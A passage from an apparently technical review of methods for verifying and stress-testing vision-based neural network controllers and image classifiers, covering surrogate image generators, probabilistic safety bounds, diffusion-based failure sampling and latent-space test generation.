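| Katz and colleagues | 55 | 661 | 22 s |
| Composition | 40 | 383 | 22 s |
| Composition and 2-step unrolling | 25 | 240 | 26 s |

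The final set from Katz's method is 175 per cent larger than the set from two-step unrolling. (In this rerun, Katz's method took 22 seconds to converge, compared with the 16 that Katz and colleagues reported.) When Cai and colleagues made the problem harder by doubling the height and width of the cells, only two-step unrolling could prove that the aircraft stayed on the runway.

Their second test was an emergency braking system, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and a network sets the brakes from a 32 × 32 image. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Rounding to whole cells greatly overestimated how far slow cars could travel. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres between control steps, but each cell is 60 centimetres long. In the single-step analysis, the reachable set of such a car, starting almost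 60 metres away, extends to the obstacle after 99 steps, or about five seconds, although the car could travel at most 1.5 metres in that time.

The first three rows of results below are for a convolutional network, and the last is for a transformer, a more recent and larger design. A cell counts as unsafe if Cai and colleagues found a simulated crash that started in it.

| Controller | Unsafe cells | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided |
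|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 decisions per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 decisions per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 decisions per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

Of the three controllers, the slowest is the easiest to verify and has the most proved cells, because the car moves further between steps and the analysis rounds less often. It also crashes from the most cells, so choosing a controller by its number of proved cells would select the least safe one.

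The braking proofs also cover only a narrow range of the 32 × 32 images the generator can produce. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the extended version of the paper, each of the generator's four latent variables follows a standard normal distribution. The proofs restrict all four to between −0.01 and 0.01. The probability of drawing a value in that range is about 0.008 for one variable and four in a billion for all four. The proofs therefore cover roughly one picture of the stopped vehicle at each distance, with tiny variations.

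Even so, the three-step analysis of the transformer took about 3,600 machine-hours. For the much smaller taxiing network, the exact method took 51 hours for one step and 3,955 hours for two. Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with more than two state variables.

### From generated images to real ones

Both sets of proofs concern generated images, and Cai and colleagues say plainly that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, tried to close this gap with an explicit assumption. Let h(s, ω) be the real camera image at state s, where ω stands for everything else about the scene, such as the light and the road surface. They assume that for every s and every ω there is some z with

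‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

In words, every image the camera could ever take lies within a distance ε of some image the generator can draw.

The paper's first theorem follows from this. If the analysis covers every generated image and every image within ε of one, the reachable set it calculates contains every state the real system can reach. The proof goes one step at a time. Both systems start in the same state. If the real system's state is in the calculated set at some step, the real image there is within ε of a generated one, so the analysis has already covered it. The controller's response to that image then leads to a state in the next calculated set. So if the calculated sets contain no unsafe state for some number of steps, the real system is safe for that many steps, provided the equations of motion are also correct.

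The value of ε matters because allowing for it brings pixel noise back into the problem. In the taxiing task, changing each of 128 pixels by 0.028 at every step was enough to drive the aircraft off course. The Euclidean distance between the original and changed images is 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. A proof for that controller is unlikely to succeed if it has to allow for differences this large. The generator would therefore have to match every real image to well within a third of the reference distance Katz and colleagues used, which is the distance produced by turning one pixel from black to white.

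The second theorem avoids dividing the state space into cells. This is a practical necessity for a system like a drone, whose position and orientation take seven numbers to describe. At 128 divisions each, that would be more than 500 trillion cells. Ma and colleagues instead draw N starting states at random from those the system will meet in use and try to verify each one for a fixed number of steps. If they succeed for V of them, then with confidence 1 − δ,

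probability that a random start is safe ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

They call this guarantee semi-probabilistic. It allows for some unsafe starting states, but for each verified starting state it covers every image the assumption permits.

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states and 95 per cent confidence, so the square root is √(3.69 / 4,000), or about 0.03. Even if they verified all 2,000, the theorem would guarantee safety for only about 97 per cent of starts. A guarantee of 99 per cent would take more than 18,000 starts, all verified, and 99.9 per cent would take about 1.8 million.

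This ceiling is partly due to the formula, which works for any success rate but is loose when the rate is close to 100 per cent. If all 2,000 starts pass, an exact binomial calculation gives a lower limit of about 99.85 per cent at the same confidence. That would be a much stronger claim about the starting states, but it would depend just as heavily on the generator.

### Four tests and an untested worst case

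Ma and colleagues also changed the controller to make it easier to verify. They took one that already performed well and trained it further with a penalty based on the verification program's limits, so that the network learned to keep its reachable set small. They concentrated the training on the starting states that were hardest to verify and gradually increased the number of steps.

They tried this on four systems, each with a generator that had ten latent variables:

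- an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane, with 20,000 training images;
- a car following a lane in CARLA, with 20,000 images from several towns and conditions;
- a physical car at one-tenth scale in a miniature city, using the CARLA generator after further training on 400 hand-labelled photographs;
- a simulated drone in front of an obstacle, with 20,000 images.

The resulting controllers had higher safety bounds than those from three earlier methods of safe training. One of those methods failed completely on the drone because it tries to verify the controller for every possible image. In X-Plane, Ma and colleagues also tried a diffusion model as the generator, but the GAN led to better driving and higher bounds.

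The drone result is weaker than it first appears because the listed safety properties don't include avoiding the obstacle, which is part of the drone's task. They require only an altitude between 0.2 and 15 metres and a tilt of no more than 1.2 radians, about 69 degrees.

All of these bounds depend on the assumption about ε. To check it, Ma and colleagues took images not used in training and searched for the latent values that best reproduced each one. They repeated this with 2 to 64 latent variables. The average squared error fell quickly as the number of variables rose, and they present this as validation of the assumption. An earlier version of the paper, released in 2025, did not include this check.

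Testing on new images improves on the recall figures from 2021, but the theorem depends on the largest error, which an average can hide. If 999 images have an error of 0.1 and one has an error of 3, the average is 0.103, and the controller might fail on that one image. Ma and colleagues point out that the search for latent values can overstate an error because it may miss the best match. This makes each measurement cautious, but the average can still be far below the largest error.

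Reporting the largest error in the test set would help, but it would still leave out scenes that nobody had photographed. Rare scenes are the hardest for a generator to learn, and rare failures may occur in them. The training data also leaves out some states. The X-Plane images go up to 10 metres from the centreline, but the safety limit is 12.5 metres. In CARLA, the images stop at 0.8 metres and the limit is 1 metre. The assumption has to hold in these outer strips too, where the generator had no training examples.

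The paper gives no value of ε for any of the four tests, and its account of the verification runs does not mention widening the images by ε, which the first theorem requires. The safest reading is that the bounds apply to generated images and that extending them to real cameras remains an assumption.

### Finding failures with gradients

A tester who is looking for a failure rather than a proof can use the same construction with much larger images. Because neural networks are differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change in each latent variable would affect the outcome. Together, these slopes form the gradient, which shows how to change all the latent variables at once to make the system perform worse. Unlike a grid search, gradient descent can handle hundreds of variables.

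Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, applied this to taxiing with 128 × 128 colour images. Their generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder with 500 latent variables. One network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from the image, and a planner calculated the control inputs needed to return to the centreline. The planner gave each plan a cost, J, which rose with distance from the intended path and with control effort. Every step was differentiable, so they could calculate how the cost changed with each latent variable.

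For each real image, with latent values z₀, they searched for new values z that minimised

−J(z) + κ‖z − z₀‖²

The first term rewards images that lead to a high control cost. The second keeps the new image close to the original, and a larger κ produces milder changes. Each image took 15 gradient steps, which changed the latent variables indirectly by adjusting a matrix that transforms them. In one resulting image, the centreline was blurred as if by fog. Another looked like night, with the centreline only faintly visible.

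They then retrained the image-reading network on a mixture of real afternoon images and these generated ones. On night images from X-Plane, the average control cost was 36.2 per cent lower than after retraining with random changes in brightness, contrast and blur. On ordinary images, the network did slightly worse than the one retrained with random changes.

The night result depended on the generator having been trained on night images, as Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge. The image-reading network had not been trained on any. The search could move towards darkness because the latent space already included it. This could be useful to a developer with a broad collection of images and a limited budget for training the controller, but it does not show that the search can discover conditions missing from the collection.

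Their generator also has no separate input for the aircraft's state, so the 500 latent variables determine both the weather and the position of the runway lines. Changing these variables could therefore shift the lines and change the correct answer. Agarwal and Chinchali kept the original answer for each altered runway image, reasoning that the distance term allows only slight changes. With Katz's generator, the tester specifies the state, so the correct answer is known for each image if the generator draws that state accurately.

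Agarwal and Chinchali scored one image at a time and never generated the view after the aircraft had moved. A closed-loop search would link the steps:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(g(sₜ, zₜ)))

Here f stands for the equations of motion. The tester would use the gradient to adjust the latent variables at all time steps at once, lowering the robustness score of the whole run. Katz and colleagues suggested using their generator to find failing runs, but did not try it.

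### The size of the images

A tester chooses latent variables instead of pixels, but a verification program still has to work through every pixel inside the joined network. The proofs have therefore covered only very small images, while the gradient search could use larger ones because it only has to evaluate one image at a time.

| Work | Image | Pixel values | Latent variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
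| Katz and colleagues, taxiing | 8 × 16 grey | 128 | 2 | proof for a region of starting states |
| Cai and colleagues, braking | 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 4, within ±0.01 | proof for 57% of cells |
| Ma and colleagues, path following | 8 × 16 grey | 128 | 10 | probabilistic bound |
| Ma and colleagues, drone | 64 × 64 grey | 4,096 | 10 | probabilistic bound |
| Agarwal and Chinchali, taxiing | 128 × 128 colour | 49,152 | 500 | costly examples, no proof |

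The three path-following tests that Ma and colleagues published in 2026 use the 8 × 16 format that Julian and colleagues chose in 2020. Their drone images are 32 times larger, and the generated versions are visibly less precise. Even the drone images contain only about a fiftieth as many values as the 200 × 360 colour picture that the camera on the Cessna's wing originally took.

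## How can likely and varied failures be sampled in many dimensions?

A gradient search through a generator returns one failing run at a time. Engineers usually need examples of several kinds of failure, because fixing one kind may not fix the others. Sampling the failure distribution would cover them all, but this is difficult when a single run involves hundreds of disturbance values.

### Why many searches return one kind of failure

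An optimiser keeps changing its best candidate to improve the score. In the two-variable example, the failures lie in two separate corners. A search that reaches one corner tends to stay there, because small steps towards the other make the score worse. Adaptive stress testing has the same weakness, because a learner that can already cause a likely failure gains little by looking for a different one. This is another form of mode collapse, the fault that made Katz's small GAN draw only the gaps between dashes.

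In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) alternated between searching for failures and repairing the design, then tested each final design under 100,000 random conditions. When they searched with gradient descent, the final designs for a drone formation and a power grid seemed to handle every predicted failure, but the random tests still exposed a long tail of failures.

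The cross-entropy method looks for a distribution instead of a single point. It draws disturbances from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, keeps the ones that come closest to failure, fits the curve to them and repeats. A single bell curve fitted to the two corners would be centred between them, where the system is safe, and almost two-thirds of its samples would have |x0| below 3. Two bell curves could cover both corners, but a tester rarely knows in advance how many to use. Fitting is also harder in many dimensions, because a bell curve over 1,200 disturbance values has about 720,000 variances and covariances to estimate, unless the tester assumes that most are zero.

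Markov chain Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It starts from one disturbance and repeatedly proposes a small random change. A rule for accepting or rejecting these changes makes the chain visit each failure in proportion to its likelihood, but only if the chain runs for long enough. Small steps rarely take the chain across the safe region between two separate regions of failures, and in many dimensions it rejects most changes unless they are tiny.

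Gradients let a sampler take larger steps. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* used them to sample failures, running 10 or 20 chains from different starting points so that at least some would reach each kind of failure. Dawson and Fan did something similar with 1,280 values that described the wind around a group of drones. Both methods work best with a differentiable simulator. A compiled program with hidden internal state, like the ACAS X prototype, doesn't provide gradients.

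### Training a diffusion model to produce failures

Delecki and colleagues designed a method for black-box simulators, which they call Diffusion-based Failure Sampling, or DiFS. It trains a diffusion model on disturbance sequences, each labelled with the robustness score of the run it caused. The tester can then request a sequence with a particular score, including a failing one. At the start there are few or no failures to learn from, so the method approaches them in rounds:

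1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the disturbance model p(x), simulate them and record their scores.
2. Set a threshold at a chosen quantile of the scores, normally the median, and train the diffusion model on the labelled sequences.
3. Request 10,000 new sequences, with target scores spread evenly between the failure threshold and the current one.
4. Simulate the new sequences and label each with the score it actually produced.
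5. Lower the threshold to the same quantile of the new scores, and retrain the model on the lowest-scoring sequences collected so far.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the threshold reaches failure.

In the two-variable problem, the threshold started at about 3. DiFS took four rounds on average to lower it to the failure level, and eight without the score labels.

The other four problems were harder. A pendulum had to stay upright despite random pushes, a car had to cross an intersection, a lunar lander had to touch down on its pad, and an F-16's autopilot had to pull out of a dive. The last three systems received noisy measurements. DiFS used up to 50,000 simulated runs for the two-variable and pendulum problems and up to 100,000 for the others.

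To estimate the true failure distributions, Delecki and colleagues also collected about 1,000 failures per problem by random sampling. The lunar lander fails with a probability of only 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, so this took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. DiFS took about seven hours on the lander, although it also used a graphics processor.

They compared three properties of the samples from each method. Coverage is the fraction of true failures with at least one generated failure nearby, meaning no further away than the fifth-closest true failure. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.97, because the five closest samples are sometimes all true failures by chance. Density is higher when more of the generated failures fall where true failures are common, and it can exceed 1. The failure rate is the fraction of generated disturbances that cause a failure.

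*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), the first version of the paper, has the following averages. Each cell lists DiFS, then the cross-entropy method with two bell curves, then adaptive stress testing (AST):

| Problem | Disturbance values | Density | Coverage | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 2 | 1.00 / 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.98 / 0.26 / 0.11 | 0.90 / 0.18 / 0.87 |
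| Pendulum | 100 | 0.87 / 0.45 / 0.58 | 0.90 / 0.47 / 0.12 | 0.80 / 0.60 / 0.34 |
| Intersection | 96 | 0.91 / 0.75 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.57 / 0.88 / 0.85 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 0.65 / – / 0.11 | 0.88 / – / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0 / 0.91 |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 0.89 / 0.74 / 0.16 | 0.98 / 0.34 / 0.002 | 0.69 / 0.42 / 0.41 |

(The paper elsewhere puts DiFS's coverage of the two-variable problem at 0.84. This version also gives that problem's failure probability as 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the larger figure in the revised version is probably a misprint.)

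The failure rate alone is a poor guide to choosing a method. On the lander, 91 per cent of AST's disturbances caused a failure, compared with 67 per cent for DiFS, but AST's failures covered only 3 per cent of the true ones. AST's coverage is low partly because it is designed to look only for the most likely failure.

Low coverage doesn't always mean a method has missed a separate kind of failure. Delecki and colleagues looked for clusters in the disturbances and found two each for the pendulum and the lander. The pendulum fell to the left or right under a steady push, and the lander drifted because of steady errors in its measured position and angle. They found no separate clusters for the F-16, so AST's coverage of 0.002 there means it found a tiny part of one broad group.

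Unlike importance sampling, DiFS does not correct its samples for differences from p(x). It learns from sequences it generated itself, so an early bias could persist. The comparison with true failures suggests that any such bias was small in these five problems. Someone testing a new system would not normally have 1,000 true failures to compare against, since DiFS is meant to avoid the need to collect them.

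None of these disturbances is an image. Even the 1,200 values in the F-16 problem are errors in just six measurements at each of 200 time steps.

### An intersection with varying traffic

DiFS assumes that every run starts in the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by also giving the diffusion model the starting positions and speeds of two cars at an intersection. The car under test approaches from the south and measures the other car's position and velocity through a noisy sensor. The diffusion model generates the errors in these four measurements at 23 time steps, 92 values in all.

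Each direction from which the other car could arrive had its own model, which took 16 to 90 hours to train on one graphics processor. The random sampling used for comparison took three weeks on a computer cluster. A run counted as a failure only if the cars collided.

| Other car arrives from | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
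|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0 | 0.80 | – |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The benefit depended heavily on which direction the other car came from. The diffusion model caused collisions about 147,000 times as often as random noise when the car came from the south, but only about six times as often when it came from the north, even after the longest training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's failure rate is sometimes lower because it covers more kinds of failure. This doesn't explain why the model for the south produced failures that were both frequent and varied.

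The random failure rates are weak evidence about real cars, because Wang and colleagues chose the amount of sensor noise to produce "a reasonable failure rate". The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.6. If this is in the same units as the road, where a lane is 0.04 wide, the errors are far larger than the whole intersection.

A follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), uses smaller, faster copies of the diffusion models to generate possible failures in real time. The car takes these into account when choosing its next action. In simulation, it had fewer failures and delays than a car following a standard driving rule.

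### Importance sampling in a latent space

DiFS produces failures but does not estimate how often they occur. Importance sampling estimates their frequency but needs a distribution that covers all the failures. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) tried to make such a distribution easier to find.

A normalizing flow is a generator that works in both directions. It turns latent variables u into an output x, and it can recover the exact u from any x. It can also calculate the density of each output:

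p(x) = p(u) / |det J|

Here det J, the determinant of the flow's matrix of partial derivatives, measures how much the flow stretches the space around u. The density falls where the flow spreads the samples out.

Kruse and colleagues trained a flow on the outcomes of simulated runs, such as the final position and angle of a robot. These outcomes can form long, curved or separate clusters that a bell curve fits badly. The flow maps them to latent values that follow a standard normal distribution. The cross-entropy method then searches these latent values, and the flow converts the sampled values back into outcomes.

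| System | Values per outcome | True failure probability | Error, ordinary search | Error, latent search | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | 3 | 0.0072 | −92% | +46% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Drifting race car | 8 | 0.0062 | −96% | −4% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| F-16 | 12 | 0.0043 | −100% | −61% | 0.04 | 0.58 |

Searching the latent space was better in every case, but its estimate for the F-16 was still less than half the true probability. The failures were also common enough for random testing to work well. Kruse and colleagues trained the F-16 flow on a million simulated runs. At the true rate, about 4,300 of these would be failures, so counting them would give the probability to within about 2 per cent.

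The method makes more sense when the flow already exists and an engineer wants to try several definitions of failure. The engineer describes each type of failure with a set of example outcomes, and the method finds the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains them. It treats everything inside the ellipsoid as a failure, so it can miss a type of failure that has no examples.

### From measurement noise to images

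*RADIUM* (2024) adds a differentiable renderer to failure sampling, so the search can calculate how a change in the scene alters the camera image and, in turn, the system's behaviour. Hardware tests used a one-tenth-scale self-driving car.

DiFS could in principle choose an image generator's latent variables in the same way as it chooses measurement errors, though no published study appears to have tried this. A 20-step taxiing run needs 40 latent values with Katz's generator and 200 with those of Ma and colleagues, both within the range that DiFS has handled. But a large image generator can need more than 16,000 latent values for a single image, so 20 independent images would need over 320,000.

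Sampling likely failures also requires choosing p(x). One option is the generator's distribution over its latent variables, but this describes how often the generator draws an image, which can differ from how often a camera would record it. The idea of a "most likely" image is also problematic for large generators.

### What "likely" means for an image

*Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023) studies the starting values, or seed, of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts. Each seed consists of 16,384 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The norm of a seed is its distance from the origin, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The average squared value is 1, so the sum is close to 16,384 and the norm is close to 128. The standard deviation of the norm is only about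 0.7, so 99.7 per cent of seeds have a norm between about 126 and 130.

The probability density is highest at the origin, where every value is zero, and is about 10³⁵⁵⁸ times the density at a typical seed. But the space near the origin is so small that a random seed almost never falls there. Halving the norm from 128 to 64 raises the density by a factor of about 10²⁶⁶⁸ but shrinks the available space by a factor of about 10⁴⁹³².

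A biased coin behaves the same way. If it lands on heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Nobody will ever see this sequence, because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads.

A search for the most likely failure would therefore favour seeds that the generator almost never uses. Suppose one failing seed has a norm of 120 and another has 128. Adaptive stress testing would rank the first higher by 992 points of log-likelihood, even though its norm is 11 standard deviations below the average. The first seed's image would probably also be worse. When Samuel and colleagues changed a seed's norm without changing its direction, image quality fell as the norm rose above or dropped below 128.

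The same effect occurs with measurement noise. The most likely failing sequence for the F-16 has zero error wherever an error is not needed to cause the crash, whereas an ordinary run has errors in all 1,200 values. This may partly explain why AST's failures looked so unlike the true ones.

One remedy is to restrict the search to seeds with ordinary norms. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) rescales seeds so that the squared norm stays between the 0.1 and 99.9 per cent points of its expected distribution. With 16,384 values, this allows norms from about 125.8 to 130.2. The restriction removes the worst cases, but a seed with an ordinary norm can still be atypical. For example, a seed in which every value is 1 has a norm of 128, but no random draw would resemble it.

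Another option is to score the finished image instead of the seed. Diffusion models can estimate the density of an image, but Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found that the images with the highest densities are unlike the training data. When they changed the sampling procedure to seek high density, the models produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the change began. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling almost never produced images with such high densities.

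Karczewski and colleagues also found that blurring an image raises its estimated likelihood. For a model trained on photographs of faces, the likelihood estimates had a 97 per cent correlation with the amount of information in the image, with simpler images rated as more likely. In road scenes, the model would probably rate thick fog as more likely than a clear view of wet leaves and worn paint, regardless of which the car meets more often. A tester who ranked failures by these estimates could therefore think a failure is common just because the image has little detail.

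Densities also depend on how the tester describes the disturbance. Suppose u follows a standard normal distribution and a generator produces x = eᵘ. The density of u is highest at 0, which corresponds to x = 1, but the density of x is highest at about 0.37 because the generator squeezes small values together. The "most likely" output therefore differs between the two descriptions, but the probability that x lies between 0.5 and 2 is 51 per cent in both.

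Because of this, asking about groups of images is more meaningful than asking about single ones. For example, a tester could draw 1,000 samples from the failure distribution and count how many show rain, low sun or worn paint. The count does not depend on the choice of latent variables, and the tester does not have to identify a single most likely image. But for the count to be complete, the sampler has to cover all the failures. With coverage of 0.43, as in the western intersection scenario, it could miss whole groups.

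## How are realistic failing images found for models that judge one image at a time?

Many image models describe pictures without controlling anything. A classifier names the main object in an image, a detector draws a labelled box around each object, and a vision-language model answers written questions about the scene. A model's output for one image doesn't affect the next image, so testers don't need equations of motion or long sequences of disturbances. This makes it practical to work with full-size images.

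Testers need to know the correct answer for every generated image. In the taxiing task, the aircraft's position determined that answer. A picture of a hen has no position to determine the answer, and a search that can alter the picture freely might turn the hen into a cockerel, in which case a classifier would be right to change its answer. Testers have tried three ways of steering a generator towards failures without changing the correct answer: searching its latent variables, back-propagating from the tested model's output, and varying named features of a scene.

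### Evolving latent variables

In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) describe SINVAD, an early latent search that they first presented at a workshop in 2020. It uses a variational autoencoder trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. For handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, the encoder turns 784 pixel values into 400 latent values, a modest reduction. The main benefit is that latent values close to those of a real digit usually decode to something that looks like a digit.

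SINVAD's main search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection, recombination and random change:

1. Encode a real test image, i₀, as a list of latent values.
2. Make a population of copies and add random noise to each.
3. Decode every copy into an image, i, run the classifier on it and calculate a score.
4. Keep the copies with the lowest scores. Make new ones by joining the first part of one list to the last part of another and adding a little noise.
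5. Reset some of the changed values to their originals, so that unnecessary changes disappear.
6. Repeat from step 3.

The score is

f(i) = ∞ if the classifier's answer is unchanged, and |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise,

where E is the encoder. Like the infinite penalty in the first version of adaptive stress testing, this score gives no sense of direction until some copy changes the classifier's answer. After that, the search reduces the size of the change, so it ends close to the boundary between two classes. On ordinary test digits, the classifier's two most likely classes differ in probability by 0.996 on average. On SINVAD's digits the difference is 0.064.

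To test whether the results looked realistic, Kang and colleagues recruited about 300 people for each of two datasets, one of digits and one of letters. The images came in sets of four: a real character, SINVAD's altered version and two versions with adversarial pixel noise. People rated how much each image resembled the original class and the class the search had moved towards. SINVAD's version was the hardest to assign to one class for 55 per cent of the digits and 58 per cent of the letters.

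Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the search stays among realistic images, because pixel noise can change a classifier's output without changing what a person reads. The finding also means many of the images have no clear correct answer. If people cannot tell whether a digit is a 7 or a 9, a classifier that labels it a 9 has not made a mistake. Such images can show whether a classifier gives low confidence when it should, but they are poor evidence of errors.

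An engineer can learn more by running the search many times and counting the successes. Kang and colleagues changed the score so that only one chosen wrong class counted, then made 1,000 attempts for each pair of digits. A high success rate suggests that the classifier easily confuses the pair. They checked this by mixing up the training labels of three pairs, such as 0 and 1. With up to 10 per cent of the labels mixed, the amount of mixing correlated more strongly with the success rate (0.88) than with the error rate on ordinary test images (0.53).

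The generator can also cause errors without any search. Kang and colleagues encoded and decoded ordinary 32 × 32 photographs, changing nothing in between. A ten-class classifier's accuracy fell from 67.4 per cent on the originals to 59.5 per cent on images reconstructed by a large autoencoder and 32.6 per cent on those reconstructed by a simple one. More than half of the errors on the simple autoencoder's images therefore came from the reconstruction.

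### Adapting a diffusion model for each test

A latent search that uses only the classifier's outputs has to try many candidates to find which changes matter. A tester with access to the classifier's internals can use the gradient instead, as Agarwal and Chinchali did for taxiing images. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) apply gradients to diffusion models in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*. Their method, HyNeA, trains an add-on network separately for each test image instead of adjusting latent variables.

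The design comes from ControlNet, an add-on that lets people steer a diffusion model with an outline or a pose. It consists of a trainable copy of some of the diffusion model's blocks, while the original blocks stay fixed. The output of each stage becomes

original block's output + γ × copied block's output.

Here γ stands for connecting layers whose weights start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first. ControlNet normally learns from a large collection of images paired with outlines. HyNeA needs no such collection, because the tested model's own output supplies the training signal:

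1. Generate an image X from random noise, for example of an electric ray, and check that the classifier recognises it.
2. Choose a wrong answer t, such as "stingray".
3. Generate the image again with the add-on attached, giving X′, and run the classifier on it.
4. Calculate the loss, L = ‖X′ − X‖ + CE(y, t), where y is the classifier's output.
5. Back-propagate the loss through the classifier and every denoising step, and adjust the add-on's weights to reduce it.
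6. Repeat from step 3 until the classifier's answer changes.

The first term of the loss is the overall pixel difference, which keeps the new image close to the old one. The second is the cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier gives t a higher probability. Back-propagating through the whole denoising process takes a lot of memory, so the program discards many intermediate results and recalculates them when needed.

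Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two latent searches that use larger generators than SINVAD does. Mimicry blends the latent values of two GAN images, and GIFTbench mutates and recombines those of a diffusion model. The tests covered ten classes from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), ten attributes of faces, such as smiling or wearing a hat, and five types of object in street scenes. Each cell lists HyNeA, then Mimicry, then GIFTbench:

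| Tested model | Answers changed | Model runs per test | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ImageNet classifiers | 100% / 82–95% / 100% | 17–25 / 2,485–2,529 / 282–700 | 64–98 / 109–121 / 190–213 |
| Face attribute classifier | 100% / 1% / 47% | 30 / 2,673 / 1,796 | 221 / 52 / 1,217 |
| Street scene detector | 100% / – / 72% | 6 / – / 232 | 113 / – / 175 |

HyNeA runs the ImageNet classifiers about a hundred times less often than Mimicry, but still takes most of the time Mimicry does because each run includes a slow backward pass through the diffusion model. It also controls the final class much better than GIFTbench. On ImageNet, all of HyNeA's images ended in one of the original image's two leading classes, whereas 75 to 84 per cent of GIFTbench's ended in other classes.

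HyNeA keeps changing an image until the classifier's answer changes. It reached a failure rate of 100 per cent with all three ImageNet classifiers, so the rate cannot show which of them is the most robust. The number of runs needed might be more informative, since the vision transformer failed after 17 runs on average, compared with 25 for the two convolutional networks. But the number of runs varied so much between images that this difference is only a weak indication that the transformer is less robust.

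The result for faces is especially hard to interpret. Weissl and colleagues explain that HyNeA changes an image so that the tested model detects an attribute appearing or disappearing. If glasses actually appear on the face, a classifier that reports glasses is correct. The researchers asked people to judge only the ImageNet images, so the number of genuine errors on faces is unknown.

For ImageNet, 20 people judged whether each altered image still showed its original class and how realistic it looked:

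| Method | Original class still present | Realism, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 |

Roughly a fifth of HyNeA's reported failures may not be real failures, and for Mimicry the share is more than two-thirds. Dividing the average time per test by the share of usable failures gives the time per usable failure, a fairer measure of speed. On ImageNet this is about 110 seconds for HyNeA and about 440 for each of the others. These figures are rough because the ratings cover only 20 images each for HyNeA and Mimicry and four for GIFTbench, which supports just two of the ten classes. People also did not rate the unaltered images, so some of the lost realism may come from the diffusion model rather than the search.

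Image quality depends on how fast the add-on learns. In the ImageNet tests, very small adjustments took up to 20 minutes per image without improving it much, while large ones visibly damaged it. Testers have to find a suitable learning rate for each new dataset.

The add-on also alters the generator, so the final image may be one that the original diffusion model would never produce. A tester using SINVAD can check whether the latent values are typical. HyNeA has no equivalent check, and its penalty on pixel differences measures only how much the image has changed, so the method doesn't indicate how likely a failure is.

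### Editing features described in words

After finding a failing image, engineers still have to work out what caused the failure, as Julian and colleagues did with their noise patterns. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with possible causes that people can name. Its method, SeFaR, tests requirements of the form "if the image shows this, the model must do that". For example, a driving network must not accelerate if a vehicle is close ahead in the same lane, whatever the vehicle's colour.

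Testers first arrange such irrelevant features in a tree. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour branches into black, green, blue and an open slot for colours that nobody has listed. The search then works down the tree:

1. Collect 100 images that meet the condition and on which the model behaves correctly.
2. For each feature, use an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to make ten new versions of every image in which only that feature changes.
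3. Run the tested model on the 1,000 edited images and keep the ones on which it breaks the requirement.
4. Ask a vision-language model to compare each failing image with its original and list the differences.
5. Group similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and pick out the most common groups.
6. Edit those more specific features in the next round.

Mozumder and colleagues applied this to a network that sets steering and acceleration from one simulated road image, to an obstacle detector for a NASA test rover, and to a network that labels terrain in photographs from Mars. In the driving tests, the vision-language model identified teal as a colour that led to failures, although nobody had put it in the tree. These are some of the failure rates:

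| Requirement | Edited feature | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Green vehicle | 39.7% |
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Truck | 10.5% |
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Green truck | 25.5% |
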